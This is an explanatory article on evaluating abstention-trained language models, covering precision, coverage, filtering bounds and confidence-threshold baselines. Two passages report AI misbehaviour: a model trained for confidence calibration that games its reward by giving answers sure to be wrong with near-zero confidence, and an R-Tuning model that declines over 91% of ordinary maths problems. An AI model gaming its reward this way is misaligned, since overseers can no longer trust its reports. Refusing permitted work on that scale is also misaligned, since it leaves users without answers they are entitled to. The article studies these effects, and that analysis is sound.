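# Telling better answers from selective filtering in language models trained to abstain

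## Two ways an abstaining model can look more accurate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent answers to factual questions whether or not they have learned the facts. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, in which the model declines to answer, usually with some version of "I don't know", when its answer would probably be wrong. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention broadly as any refusal to answer, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of questions that nobody could answer. A narrower problem concerns factual questions that have an answer, which a given model may or may not get right.

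Abstention training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. This training usually raises the share of the model's answers that are correct, not counting the questions it declines. Sometimes the share rises because the model gives better answers. It can also rise because the model declines some questions it used to get wrong, while its other answers stay the same. Most real gains are probably a mixture of the two, and the figures that papers usually report first cannot separate them.

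### One result, two histories

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions before abstention training and gets 60 right. After training, it attempts 60 of the same questions, gets 48 right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 60% to 80%.

One way to reach this result is the filtering history, in which training changes none of the model's answers. The model declines 28 questions that it used to get wrong and 12 that it used to get right, which leaves 48 right and 12 wrong.

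In the second case, the correction history, the model has learned nothing about which questions to decline. It drops 40 at random, and since 60% of its old answers were right, it loses 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones. That leaves 36 right and 24 wrong. But training has also improved its answers, so it corrects 12 of the 24 errors. The result is again 48 right and 12 wrong.

| | Untuned model | Filtering history | Correction history |
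|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Declined questions the untuned model had right | – | 12 | 24 |
| Declined questions the untuned model had wrong | – | 28 | 16 |
| Wrong answers corrected | – | 0 | 12 |

An ordinary evaluation of the trained model records only the top three rows, from which four rates can be calculated. Coverage, written c, is the share of all questions that the model attempts, and it falls from 100% before training to 60% after. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and it rises from 60% to 80%. Risk, written r, is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, or one minus precision, and it falls from 40% to 20%. Total correct is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with no credit for abstentions, and it falls from 60% to 48%. Total correct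 equals coverage times precision, which after training is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Both histories produce the same four rates, so publishing all four instead of one would not help a reader tell which history occurred.

The two histories do differ in the model's forced answers, the answers it gives when it cannot abstain. Under the filtering history, these are the same as its old answers, so it would get 60 of 100 right. Under the correction history, it would get at least 72 right, counting the 48 it already has right and the 24 right answers it withheld by abstaining at random. The figure would be 80 if training had also corrected half of the 16 wrong answers the model withheld, as it did for the questions the model attempted.

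### How a model learns to decline

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) presented a standard supervised method in *R-Tuning*. They ran the model once over training questions, then put the questions where its prediction matched the reference answer into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, the training text for both sets gives the reference answer, asks whether it is accurate, and ends with "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. They then used ordinary fine-tuning on this text. A model trained this way still answers every question, so whoever runs it has to treat "unsure" as an abstention. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the reference answer for each failed question with a phrase such as "It is not known", so that the model learns to decline outright.

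Later work often uses the name R-Tuning for something closer to the variant. For example, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the R-Tuning baseline in *TruthRL* by sampling 256 responses to each training question and using "I don't know" as the label if none was correct.

Supervised training of this kind can change a model's answers as well as which questions it declines, because the training text still contains reference answers, and in the main version it contains them even for questions the model failed. In Zhang and colleagues' R-Tuning experiments on ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with R-Tuning-R attempted 44% of the test questions from familiar subject areas and got 86% of those right. The untuned model got 38% right over the whole test set and 72% on the questions the trained model attempted. So about 34 points of the rise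 came from the selection of questions and about 14 from changed answers. Some of those 14 points may only reflect learning the expected answer format, since the starting point was a raw pretrained model.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead. The model samples a group of responses to each question, and a second language model judges them. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive score more likely.

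The model can learn to abstain because abstaining earns 0, between the 1 for a correct answer and the −1 for a wrong one. If everything except a correct answer earned −1, an abstention and a wrong answer in a group of two would tie, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the group's mean is −0.5, so the abstention is above the mean and the wrong answer is below it. More generally, if a group of G responses has n_c correct and n_w wrong answers, its mean reward is (n_c − n_w)/G. An abstention's reward of 0 is above that mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same boundary from expected values in *TIAR*. If an attempt has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 2p − 1, which is less than the 0 for abstaining whenever p is below one half.

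Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one correct answer penalizes abstention, which is slightly too strong. A group with one correct answer, one abstention and three wrong answers has a mean reward of −0.4, so the update favors the abstention. Their training curves do show abstention falling over time in groups that contain a correct answer, so the general tendency holds.

The +1 is the important part of this reward for identifying where a precision gain comes from. Whenever a group contains a mix of outcomes, training reinforces its correct answers most strongly. TruthRL therefore trains the model to answer correctly and to decline in the same run, so there is no reason to expect only one of these behaviors to change.

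The alternative to both methods is confidence thresholding, which leaves the model unchanged. The model answers every question, a separate procedure gives each answer a confidence score, and the system withholds answers that score below a chosen cutoff. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the R-Tuning one) call this selective answering in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. Because thresholding cannot change an answer, any gain in precision comes from filtering alone. This makes it the natural baseline for a trained model. The operator can also move the cutoff later, whereas a model trained to abstain has one built-in answer rate.

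### Why the headline numbers mislead

In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues compare two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. On 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones.

The cautious model has higher precision than the second model, 99% against 90%. It also has a lower hallucination rate, which in this literature usually means wrong answers as a share of all questions, at 0.05% against 8%. But it answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, against 72% for the second model. None of these figures shows which model abstains better, because the models attempt such different numbers of questions. The second model might also reach 99% precision if it gave only its 500 most confident answers. It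 has far more than the 495 correct answers this would require, so the result depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the published totals don't measure.

Any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstentions. Total correct counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so abstaining can never raise a model's score. The hallucination rate treats abstentions like correct answers, which means a model can never do worse by abstaining. Scores that subtract wrong answers from correct ones place an abstention halfway between the two. Precision counts only the questions a model answers, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers are lost to abstention.

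The hallucination rate is probably the easiest of these to improve without improving anything else. If the untuned model in the invented case declined 40 questions at random and corrected none of its answers, it would give 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would drop from 40% to 24%, but its precision would stay at 60%.

Wei and colleagues report results very close to this. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on the question-answering benchmark CRAG with no documents to consult. The untuned model got 30.6% of questions right and 48.1% wrong, and declined the rest. After R-Tuning, it got 14.5% right and 21.9% wrong. The hallucination rate fell by more than half, but precision rose only from 38.9% to 39.8%. Randomly discarding the untuned model's answers until the same number remained would have left about 14.2% right and 22.2% wrong. These totals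 do not prove that the model declined at random, since good selection combined with new errors on questions it had answered correctly could also produce them, but they show that a halved hallucination rate establishes little on its own.

TruthRL did much better from the same starting point, answering 24.9% of questions correctly and 8.7% incorrectly. Whether this is an improvement over the starting point still depends on the measure, since precision nearly doubled, to 74%, but the share of questions answered correctly fell by almost six percentage points.

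Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. In the R-Tuning paper, "accuracy" for a model that can decline means correct answers divided by the questions it was willing to answer, which is precision. In the TruthRL paper, it means correct answers divided by all questions, which is total correct. The trained model in the invented case has an accuracy of 80% by the first definition and 48% by the second. Wen and colleagues call precision "reliable accuracy" and use "abstention precision" for the share of abstentions that fall on questions where the model should have abstained. They conclude that no single metric captures every aspect of performance and recommend reporting several together. This is sound advice, but a paper could follow it and still not show whether a gain came from filtering or correction.

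### What turns on the difference

A developer's best next step depends on which of the two histories occurred. If a trained model's gain is all filtering, a confidence threshold on the original model might give the same precision without retraining, and the cutoff could be stricter for medical questions than for trivia. If the gain comes from corrected answers, the part of the training that taught the model to decline may have contributed nothing, or done harm. In the correction history, the trained model could have given at least 72 correct answers out of 100, but it gave 48 because it was also declining at random. A developer who saw only the rise in precision from 60% to 80% might credit the abstention reward and make it stronger next time.

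In both histories, users get 12 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, but an "I don't know" means something different in each. Under the filtering history, a user who insisted on an answer would get a wrong one 28 times out of 40, or 70% of the time, so the abstention is a useful warning. Under the correction history, with the declined answers unchanged, the user would get a wrong one 40% of the time. That is the untuned model's ordinary error rate, so the user learns nothing about the question from the abstention.

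How much a lost answer matters depends on the person and the task. Wen and colleagues note that users differ in how much caution they want, and cite several studies in which training on abstention examples led models to refuse questions they should have answered. The loss can be severe when the questions differ from those in training. Wei and colleagues tested models trained on CRAG with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untuned model solved 83.0% of the problems. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

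## What filtering alone can produce: a check from published counts

Published counts of right, wrong and declined answers, together with the untuned model's forced accuracy, can sometimes rule out filtering as the whole explanation for a trained model's higher precision. Forced accuracy, a, is the share of questions the model gets right when it has to answer all of them. The reader can calculate the highest precision that filtering the untuned model's answers could have produced, and check whether the trained model exceeded it.

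### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose a model answers every question and gets a share a of them right. Training then leaves its answers unchanged but makes it withhold some, so that it attempts a share c of the questions. If it withholds at random, then on average right answers make up a share c × a of all questions and wrong answers c × (1 − a), so precision is (c × a)/c = a, the same as before. This is the baseline for a filter with no information about which answers are wrong. Precision would fall below it if the filter withheld right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

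The best possible filter withholds wrong answers first. If c is at most a, right answers can fill every attempt, so precision is 1. If c is larger than a, the filter keeps every right answer and must fill the remaining c − a attempts with wrong ones, so precision is a/c. Rabanser and Papernot call this the perfect-ordering upper bound in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues gave the same derivation for image classifiers in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), and noted that a filter reaches the bound if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The derivation only counts answers, so it also applies to language models.

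For an untuned model with a forced accuracy of 60%, the limits are:

| Coverage after training | Precision with random withholding | Precision with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 60% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 60% | 85.7% |
| 60% or less | 60% | 100% |

Real filters usually fall between the two columns, depending on how good their confidence scores are. The ceiling is high because a perfect filter keeps even lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that guesses blindly gets about a quarter of its guesses right, and the filter would have to separate those from the wrong ones.

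### The same test on counts

The trained model's precision is t/c, where t is its total correct. When c is larger than a, the ceiling is a/c, so precision exceeds the ceiling only if t is greater than a. The reader can therefore skip the ceiling and check whether total correct went up. Filtering cannot add right answers, so if the trained model gets more questions right than the untuned model did when forced to answer, at least some of its answers must have improved.

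If an untuned model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and after training it attempts 80 and gets 64 right, filtering alone cannot explain the result. Its precision is 80%, above the 75% ceiling, and its total correct has risen by four.

The rise of four is also a lower bound on the number of net corrections, meaning wrong answers corrected minus right answers broken. Any right answers that the model withheld pulled the total down, so corrections must have made up for those too:

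net corrections = rise in total correct + right answers withheld

If the untuned model got all 20 declined questions wrong, there were four net corrections. If the tuned model declined at random, it gave up about 12 right answers, and there were about 16 net corrections. If it declined only questions the untuned model got right, there were 24. The counts don't show which of these happened. The minimum of four corrections in 80 attempts equals the five percentage points by which precision exceeds the ceiling.

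The same equation shows why we can't infer from a fall in total correct whether the model corrected any answers. In the correction history, the model corrected 12 answers but withheld 24 right ones, so the total fell by 12. The total fell by the same amount in the filtering history, which had no corrections.

### Where the test has no power

A model cannot get more questions right than it attempts, so once coverage falls to the untuned model's forced accuracy or below, total correct cannot rise, however much the answers have improved. If the untuned model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the trained model attempts 60 and gets every one right, a perfect filter could have done the same. The test is demanding even at higher coverage. At 70% coverage, the trained model needs a precision above 85.7% to get more than 60 right.

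Training that produces a lot of abstention tends to give results in this blind region. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They rewarded right and wrong answers as TruthRL does, but varied the reward for "I don't know". The untuned Qwen-3-4B-Instruct got 67.5% right when it wasn't given the option to abstain. After training with an abstention reward of 0.3, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, and declined to answer about 41%.

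Precision rose from 67.5% to about 82%, but coverage was only about 58%. Because coverage was below the untuned model's accuracy, a perfect filter could have reached 100% precision without improving any answers, so this test cannot show that the answers improved. A fairly ordinary filter could account for the whole gain, since only about 53% of the answers it withheld would have to be wrong, compared with 32.5% of all the untuned model's answers. Random withholding combined with net corrections on about 9% of all questions would fit the results just as well.

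With an abstention reward of 0, coverage stayed at about 83%, outside the blind region. The model got 55.7% right and 27.0% wrong, for a precision of about 67%, almost exactly the random floor. It may have learned nothing about which questions to decline, or it may have selected well while its answers got worse. There is some reason to suspect the second, because with a reward of −0.5 the same model never abstained and got only 60.6% right. But Jha and colleagues evaluated on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence either way. A much larger change appeared when they trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Total correct rose from 49.6% to 66.0% with no abstentions, so filtering played no part.

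### Inconclusive results outside the blind region

Results can also be inconclusive when coverage is well above the untuned accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) compares search agents (models that look up information before answering) after supervised training on different mixtures of example runs. Averaged over three benchmarks, the agent trained with no refusals answered every question and got 53.0% right. The agent trained with 10% refusals declined 10.9% of questions and got 52.5% of all questions right. Its reported precision was 59.3%. A perfect filter that declined the same share of the first agent's answers would have reached 53.0/89.1, or 59.5%.

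The result is just under the ceiling, so filtering alone could in principle have produced it, but the filter would have had to be remarkably accurate. The agent declined 10.9% of questions, yet total correct fell by only 0.5 points. About 95% of the withheld answers would therefore have to be ones the first agent got wrong, when only 47% of its answers overall were wrong. It seems more likely that the two agents, which came from separate training runs, answered some questions differently. The counts don't prove this, but they do show how accurate the filter would have had to be, which is worth calculating whenever the strict test fails.

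OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives all three counts for two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

Precision is 24/99, or about 24%, for o4-mini and 22/48, or about 46%, for the newer model. The newer model's coverage is 48%, twice o4-mini's accuracy, so the test can detect gains beyond what filtering could produce. A perfect filter on o4-mini's answers would reach a precision of 24/48, or 50%, at the same coverage. The newer model's precision is below this, and its total correct is slightly lower than o4-mini's, so the result is inconclusive. To reproduce the newer model's counts, a filter would have to withhold wrong answers on 49% of all questions and right answers on only 2%. These are two different models rather than one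 model before and after abstention training, so the example illustrates only the arithmetic.

A leaderboard result from February 2026 compares two more closely related models. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports that the newer model answered 53% of questions correctly on the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience, "comparable" to the older model, and that its hallucination rate was 50%, down from 88%. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate differently from most papers, dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

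If the older model also got exactly 53% right, its wrong answers made up 88% of the other 47%, or about 41% of all questions. The newer model answered 23.5% of all questions wrong, a drop of about 18 percentage points, with no drop in right answers. Without changing any answers, only a perfect filter could do this, so a small difference between the two accuracies would decide whether the result exceeds what filtering alone can produce. Changed answers are a likelier explanation, especially since the newer model also improved at coding and reasoning. But the test requires a rise in total correct answers, and "comparable" doesn't establish one.

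### What the comparison requires

Both models have to answer the same questions. When Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes most models' lower scores to this change. Comparing the untuned model's old score with the trained model's new one could therefore hide a real rise in the number of correct answers. The grader should also be the same, because a more lenient one can mark more answers correct without any change in the model. Both models should also have the same search tools and documents, since these can improve answers whether or not training did.

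The set of questions also has to be large enough. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different totals on two runs. Suppose an untuned model always gets 40 of 100 questions right, never gets another 20, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. It averages 60 right, but a second run would get at least four more right than the first about one time in five. The rise from 60 to 64 in the passing case could therefore be luck. Averaging several runs of each model makes this less likely.

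The check also requires the untuned model to answer every question, but many ordinary chat models decline some even without abstention training. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, for instance, reports that o1-mini and o1-preview declined more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. When an untuned model abstains, its published count of correct answers leaves out questions it would have got right if forced to answer, so that count is too low a ceiling on what filtering alone can produce. The trained model can then appear to pass the check just by attempting questions that the untuned model could have answered correctly but declined.

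Jha and colleagues tested the untuned Granite model on the medical questions with and without an "I don't know" option. It got 44.8% right and declined 6.6% with the option, and got 46.8% right without it. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 46.4% right, which is 1.6 points above the first baseline and 0.4 points below the second. Whether training appears to have helped therefore depends on the baseline, though neither difference means much on about 100 questions.

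If only the abstaining baseline is available, the reader can still bound its forced accuracy. Provided that forcing the model to answer doesn't change the answers it already gave, its forced accuracy is at least the published total correct and at most that figure plus the share of questions it declined. A trained model that beats the upper limit passes the test. For Granite the limits are 44.8% and 51.4%, so the trained model's 46.4% is inconclusive.

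The limits on forced accuracy can be wide. For the untuned Qwen model in Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiment, they run from 30.6% to 51.9%. Coverage after TruthRL was 33.6%. At that coverage, filtering alone could produce precision of up to 91%, even if forced accuracy was at the lower limit. The trained model's precision was 74%, so the result is inconclusive whatever the forced accuracy was.

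## Building the baseline: a confidence threshold on the untuned model

A perfect filter, which nobody can build, and a random filter, which has no practical use, mark the limits of what filtering could do. Whether filtering explains a trained model's precision depends on how well a practical filter would work on the untuned model's answers. Confidence thresholding is such a filter, and how well it works depends mostly on the confidence score.

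### From forced answers to a cutoff

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the untuned model every test question, with a prompt that asks for an answer and doesn't offer "I don't know" as an option. Record one answer per question.
2. Attach a confidence score to each answer, leaving the answer as it is.
3. Sort the answers from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Choose a cutoff and withhold every answer that scores below it.

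To compare this baseline with a trained model that attempts 60 of 100 questions, the evaluator keeps the untuned model's 60 answers with the highest confidence scores and counts how many are right. The cutoff depends only on the scores, so the evaluator can set it without knowing which answers are right.

In their 2026 comparison of thresholding with abstention training, Zhang and colleagues generated each recorded answer by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Some of their scores required extra sampled answers, which they used only to calculate the score. Replacing the recorded answer with the most common sampled one might have corrected some errors, and the baseline would then no longer measure the effect of filtering alone. When several answers tied at the cutoff, they chose among them at random.

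### Five confidence scores

The cheapest score uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. The mean log-probability of an answer is

s = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the answer's n tokens as it wrote them. An answer with two tokens, at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, scores (ln 0.9 + ln 0.4)/2, or about −0.51. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

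This score measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A correct answer can score badly because the model could equally well have phrased it another way. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning often contains the answer already, so the final tokens may be highly probable even if the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues left the reasoning tokens out of the average, but the probabilities of the answer tokens still depended on that reasoning.

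P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt and asks the model whether the answer is true. If the model gives probability p_T to "True" and p_F to "False", the score is

P(True) = p_T / (p_T + p_F)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "True", 0.10 to "False" and the rest to other words, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. The same model produces both the answer and the verdict, so false information that led to a wrong answer can also lead the model to judge that answer "True".

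Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra responses per question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and put two answers in the same cluster only if each implied the other. If p_k is the share of the samples in cluster k, the entropy is

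H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

and the confidence score is −H, so that more agreement gives a higher score. Suppose the ten samples fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so H is about 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. H would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Semantic entropy gives the best possible score to a model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times. The score is also computed per question, so it does not depend on which answer the evaluator recorded. In the example, the recorded answer scores −0.80 whether it matches the cluster of seven or the single stray sample. Ties are common too, because ten samples allow only 42 combinations of cluster sizes. If all ten samples agree on 40% of the questions, semantic entropy cannot rank the answers to those questions against each other.

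A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues based theirs on work by Orgad and colleagues. They took the hidden state h, the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces, at the final token of each response, and fitted a logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting the weights w and the constant b takes one training run on answers that a grader has already marked right or wrong. After that, each new score is trivial to calculate.

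The remaining score is the confidence that the model states in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model its own answer and had it pick one of ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With only ten categories, many answers tie. The stated levels are also often too high. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found overconfidence in both pretrained models and models trained with reinforcement learning.

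The five scores differ in what they require:

| Score | Extra work per question | Graded answers needed? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | None | No | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | One short prompt | No | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more responses, then comparisons between them | No | Text only |
| Probe | One small calculation | Yes | Hidden states |
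| Stated confidence | One short prompt | No | Text only |

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but it is then no longer untuned, and its answers may change too. Tan and colleagues explain how this training can go wrong. Suppose the reward depends only on how closely the stated confidence c fits the outcome, with −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 0.6, which gives an expected reward of −0.24. It could get almost 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence near 0. Adding one point for each correct answer removes this incentive, because trying to answer correctly then has an expected reward of 0.36. Tan and colleagues report that models did exploit such badly designed rewards on practical datasets. A baseline that uses trained confidence statements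 therefore needs a check that the forced answers still match those of the untuned model.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are right. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other, and the baseline depends on ranking.

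Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a recalibration changes these to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The cutoff that means "80% sure" has moved, but an evaluator who keeps the top two answers still keeps the same two. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, because it keeps the same answers, and so the same risk, at every coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how much a bad order costs. Let η be the true probability that the model's answer to a question is right. Let A be the set of answers that the score keeps at coverage c, and let A* be the set of the same size with the highest values of η. The ranking error is

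ε_rank(c) = (average η in A*) − (average η in A)

For example, suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 of being right, and the score ranks the 0.4 answer above the 0.8 answer. Keeping the top two gives an average of 0.65, while the best two would give 0.85, so the ranking error is 0.20. Recalibration doesn't change which two answers are kept or which two are best, so the error stays the same. Reducing it requires information that changes the order. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on an image benchmark, a standard recalibration method improved calibration but left the distance from perfect ordering largely unchanged. Combining five separately trained networks, which reorders the predictions, reduced that distance the most.

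Recalibration usually preserves the order of answers by confidence, with two small exceptions. Some methods map a range of scores to a single value, which creates ties. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the model's raw score for each option by a constant T before converting the scores to probabilities, and with three or more options this can occasionally swap two answers. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one answer's confidence falls from 0.576 at T = 1 to 0.411 at T = 3, while another's falls from 0.512 to 0.428, so the second answer now ranks higher. Kumaran and colleagues say that temperature scaling preserves the order, but this is guaranteed only for two options, and their questions have four. Swaps happen only with particular combinations of raw scores, so they are unlikely to matter much.

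Calibration matters when an operator has to choose a threshold in advance, without graded answers to check it against. To withhold every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right, the operator has to rely on a score of 0.8 meaning 80%. With a few hundred graded answers to the same kind of questions, the operator can instead look up which raw score corresponds to the desired risk, even if the raw scores are numbers like −0.51.

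A threshold chosen this way still misses the target coverage slightly, because the sample is finite. Rabanser and Papernot give the typical error in coverage as on the order of √(c(1 − c)/m) for target coverage c and m questions. For a target of 70%, that is about 2 percentage points with 512 questions and about 5 with 100.

### Which scores rank answers best

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

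Kumaran and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which they had converted to multiple choice with four options. The calibration error in their results is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

| Model | AUROC, log-probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error after recalibration |
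|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.241 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.266 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.187 | 0.005 |

Log-probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did in all four models. Elsewhere in the paper, Kumaran and colleagues report a much higher AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's log-probability, so which score ranks better is more certain than the exact values.

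The last two columns show that a well-calibrated confidence score can still be poor for filtering. After recalibration, GPT-4o's stated confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, but a right answer still scored higher than a wrong one only about 55% of the time. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, so giving every answer a score of 0.637 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

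Log-probability did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, and measured rejection precision, the share of withheld answers that were wrong. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, rejection precision was 59.5% for log-probability, 74.8% for P(True) and 84.6% for semantic entropy. Based on the error rates implied by their published figures, withholding answers at random would have given about 55%, so log-probability was only slightly better than random. On PopQA, one of the three question sets, it was slightly worse than random for two of the models.

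One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues had their models reason before answering, while Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single number with no reasoning. If the written reasoning already determines the answer, the probability of the final tokens is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. The two studies also used different models and question formats, so this explanation is only a guess. Still, a paper that uses log-probability as its only baseline for a reasoning model should show that log-probability ranks the model's answers better than chance.

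A weak confidence score in the baseline makes abstention training look better than it is. On TriviaQA, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 39.8% of its answers wrong. Withholding the 27.3% of answers with the lowest log-probability would have reduced the error rate among the rest only to 38.3%, while withholding the same share by semantic entropy would have reduced it to 22.1%. Switching the baseline from log-probability to semantic entropy therefore shrinks the apparent advantage of the same TruthRL model, at the same coverage, from 22 points to 6.

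A probe can use far more information than log-probability, which reduces an answer to a single number about its wording. If certain patterns in the hidden state tend to accompany errors on a type of question, the probe can learn them from graded answers. On the untuned models, Zhang and colleagues' probe did about as well as semantic entropy. Its average risk was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than semantic entropy's at the answer rates of all five trained variants they compared. After they trained the models for accuracy, the probe did better than semantic entropy.

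A probe isn't always better than a simpler score. Kumaran and colleagues fitted one to Gemma 3 27B and got an AUROC of at most 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 they report for log-probability. Their probe used activations from just before the model answered, and they had about 2,000 questions, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 per question set for Zhang and colleagues. It is therefore safer to try several scores than to assume the most elaborate will work best. The evaluator should choose among them on held-out questions, since choosing on the test questions would give the baseline a small unfair advantage.

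### Keeping the comparison fair

The untuned model needs a prompt that asks only for an answer. Zhang and colleagues used such a prompt for the baseline, but let the models trained with reinforcement learning to abstain reply "I don't know". If the baseline also has that option, it may decline many questions before the threshold is applied. When Kumaran and colleagues added an option to abstain, along with a warning to be careful, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions it had previously answered. A threshold applied to the remaining answers could not match the share of questions attempted by a trained model if that share is above 43.4%.

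Changing the prompt can also change the answers. When GPT-4o was given the option to abstain, its most probable answer other than abstaining differed from the one it had chosen without that option in 18% of the questions. If the untuned and trained models are run with different prompts, some of the difference between them may therefore come from the wording. Running the untuned model with both prompts would show how large this effect is.

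Telling the model to abstain below a certain confidence is a poor substitute for applying a cutoff to its measured confidence. Kumaran and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to abstain if it was less than T% sure, and varied T. For answers with a measured confidence of 80%, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when T was only about 46. Given the same instruction, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until T reached 80, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try other wordings to get it to abstain reliably.

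Untuned models are also more likely to break the required output format, for example by repeating themselves until they reach the output limit. Counting these failures as wrong answers would make the baseline look worse for reasons unrelated to abstention. Zhang and colleagues instead compared all methods on the questions for which they all gave a usable output. This is fairer to the baseline, but the results then describe only those questions.

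A probe must never be fitted on the test questions. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so the probe could pick up chance patterns in the test answers and appear to rank them very well. Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs on training questions, after removing any that also appeared in the validation or test sets. They used 80% of the rest for fitting and 20% for choosing the probe's settings. A cutoff meant for deployment should also come from held-out questions.

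Anyone with access to a new model's token probabilities can calculate log-probability immediately, but a probe requires thousands of questions with known answers, and its success partly reflects what it learned from them. A probe is still a fair baseline if the trained model learned from the same questions. R-Tuning and TruthRL both use known answers, so if log-probability is the only baseline, the trained model has information that the baseline lacks. A probe fitted on extra data would give the baseline the advantage. Ideally, a paper would report semantic entropy to show how well filtering works without labels, and a probe to show how well it works with the labels used in training.

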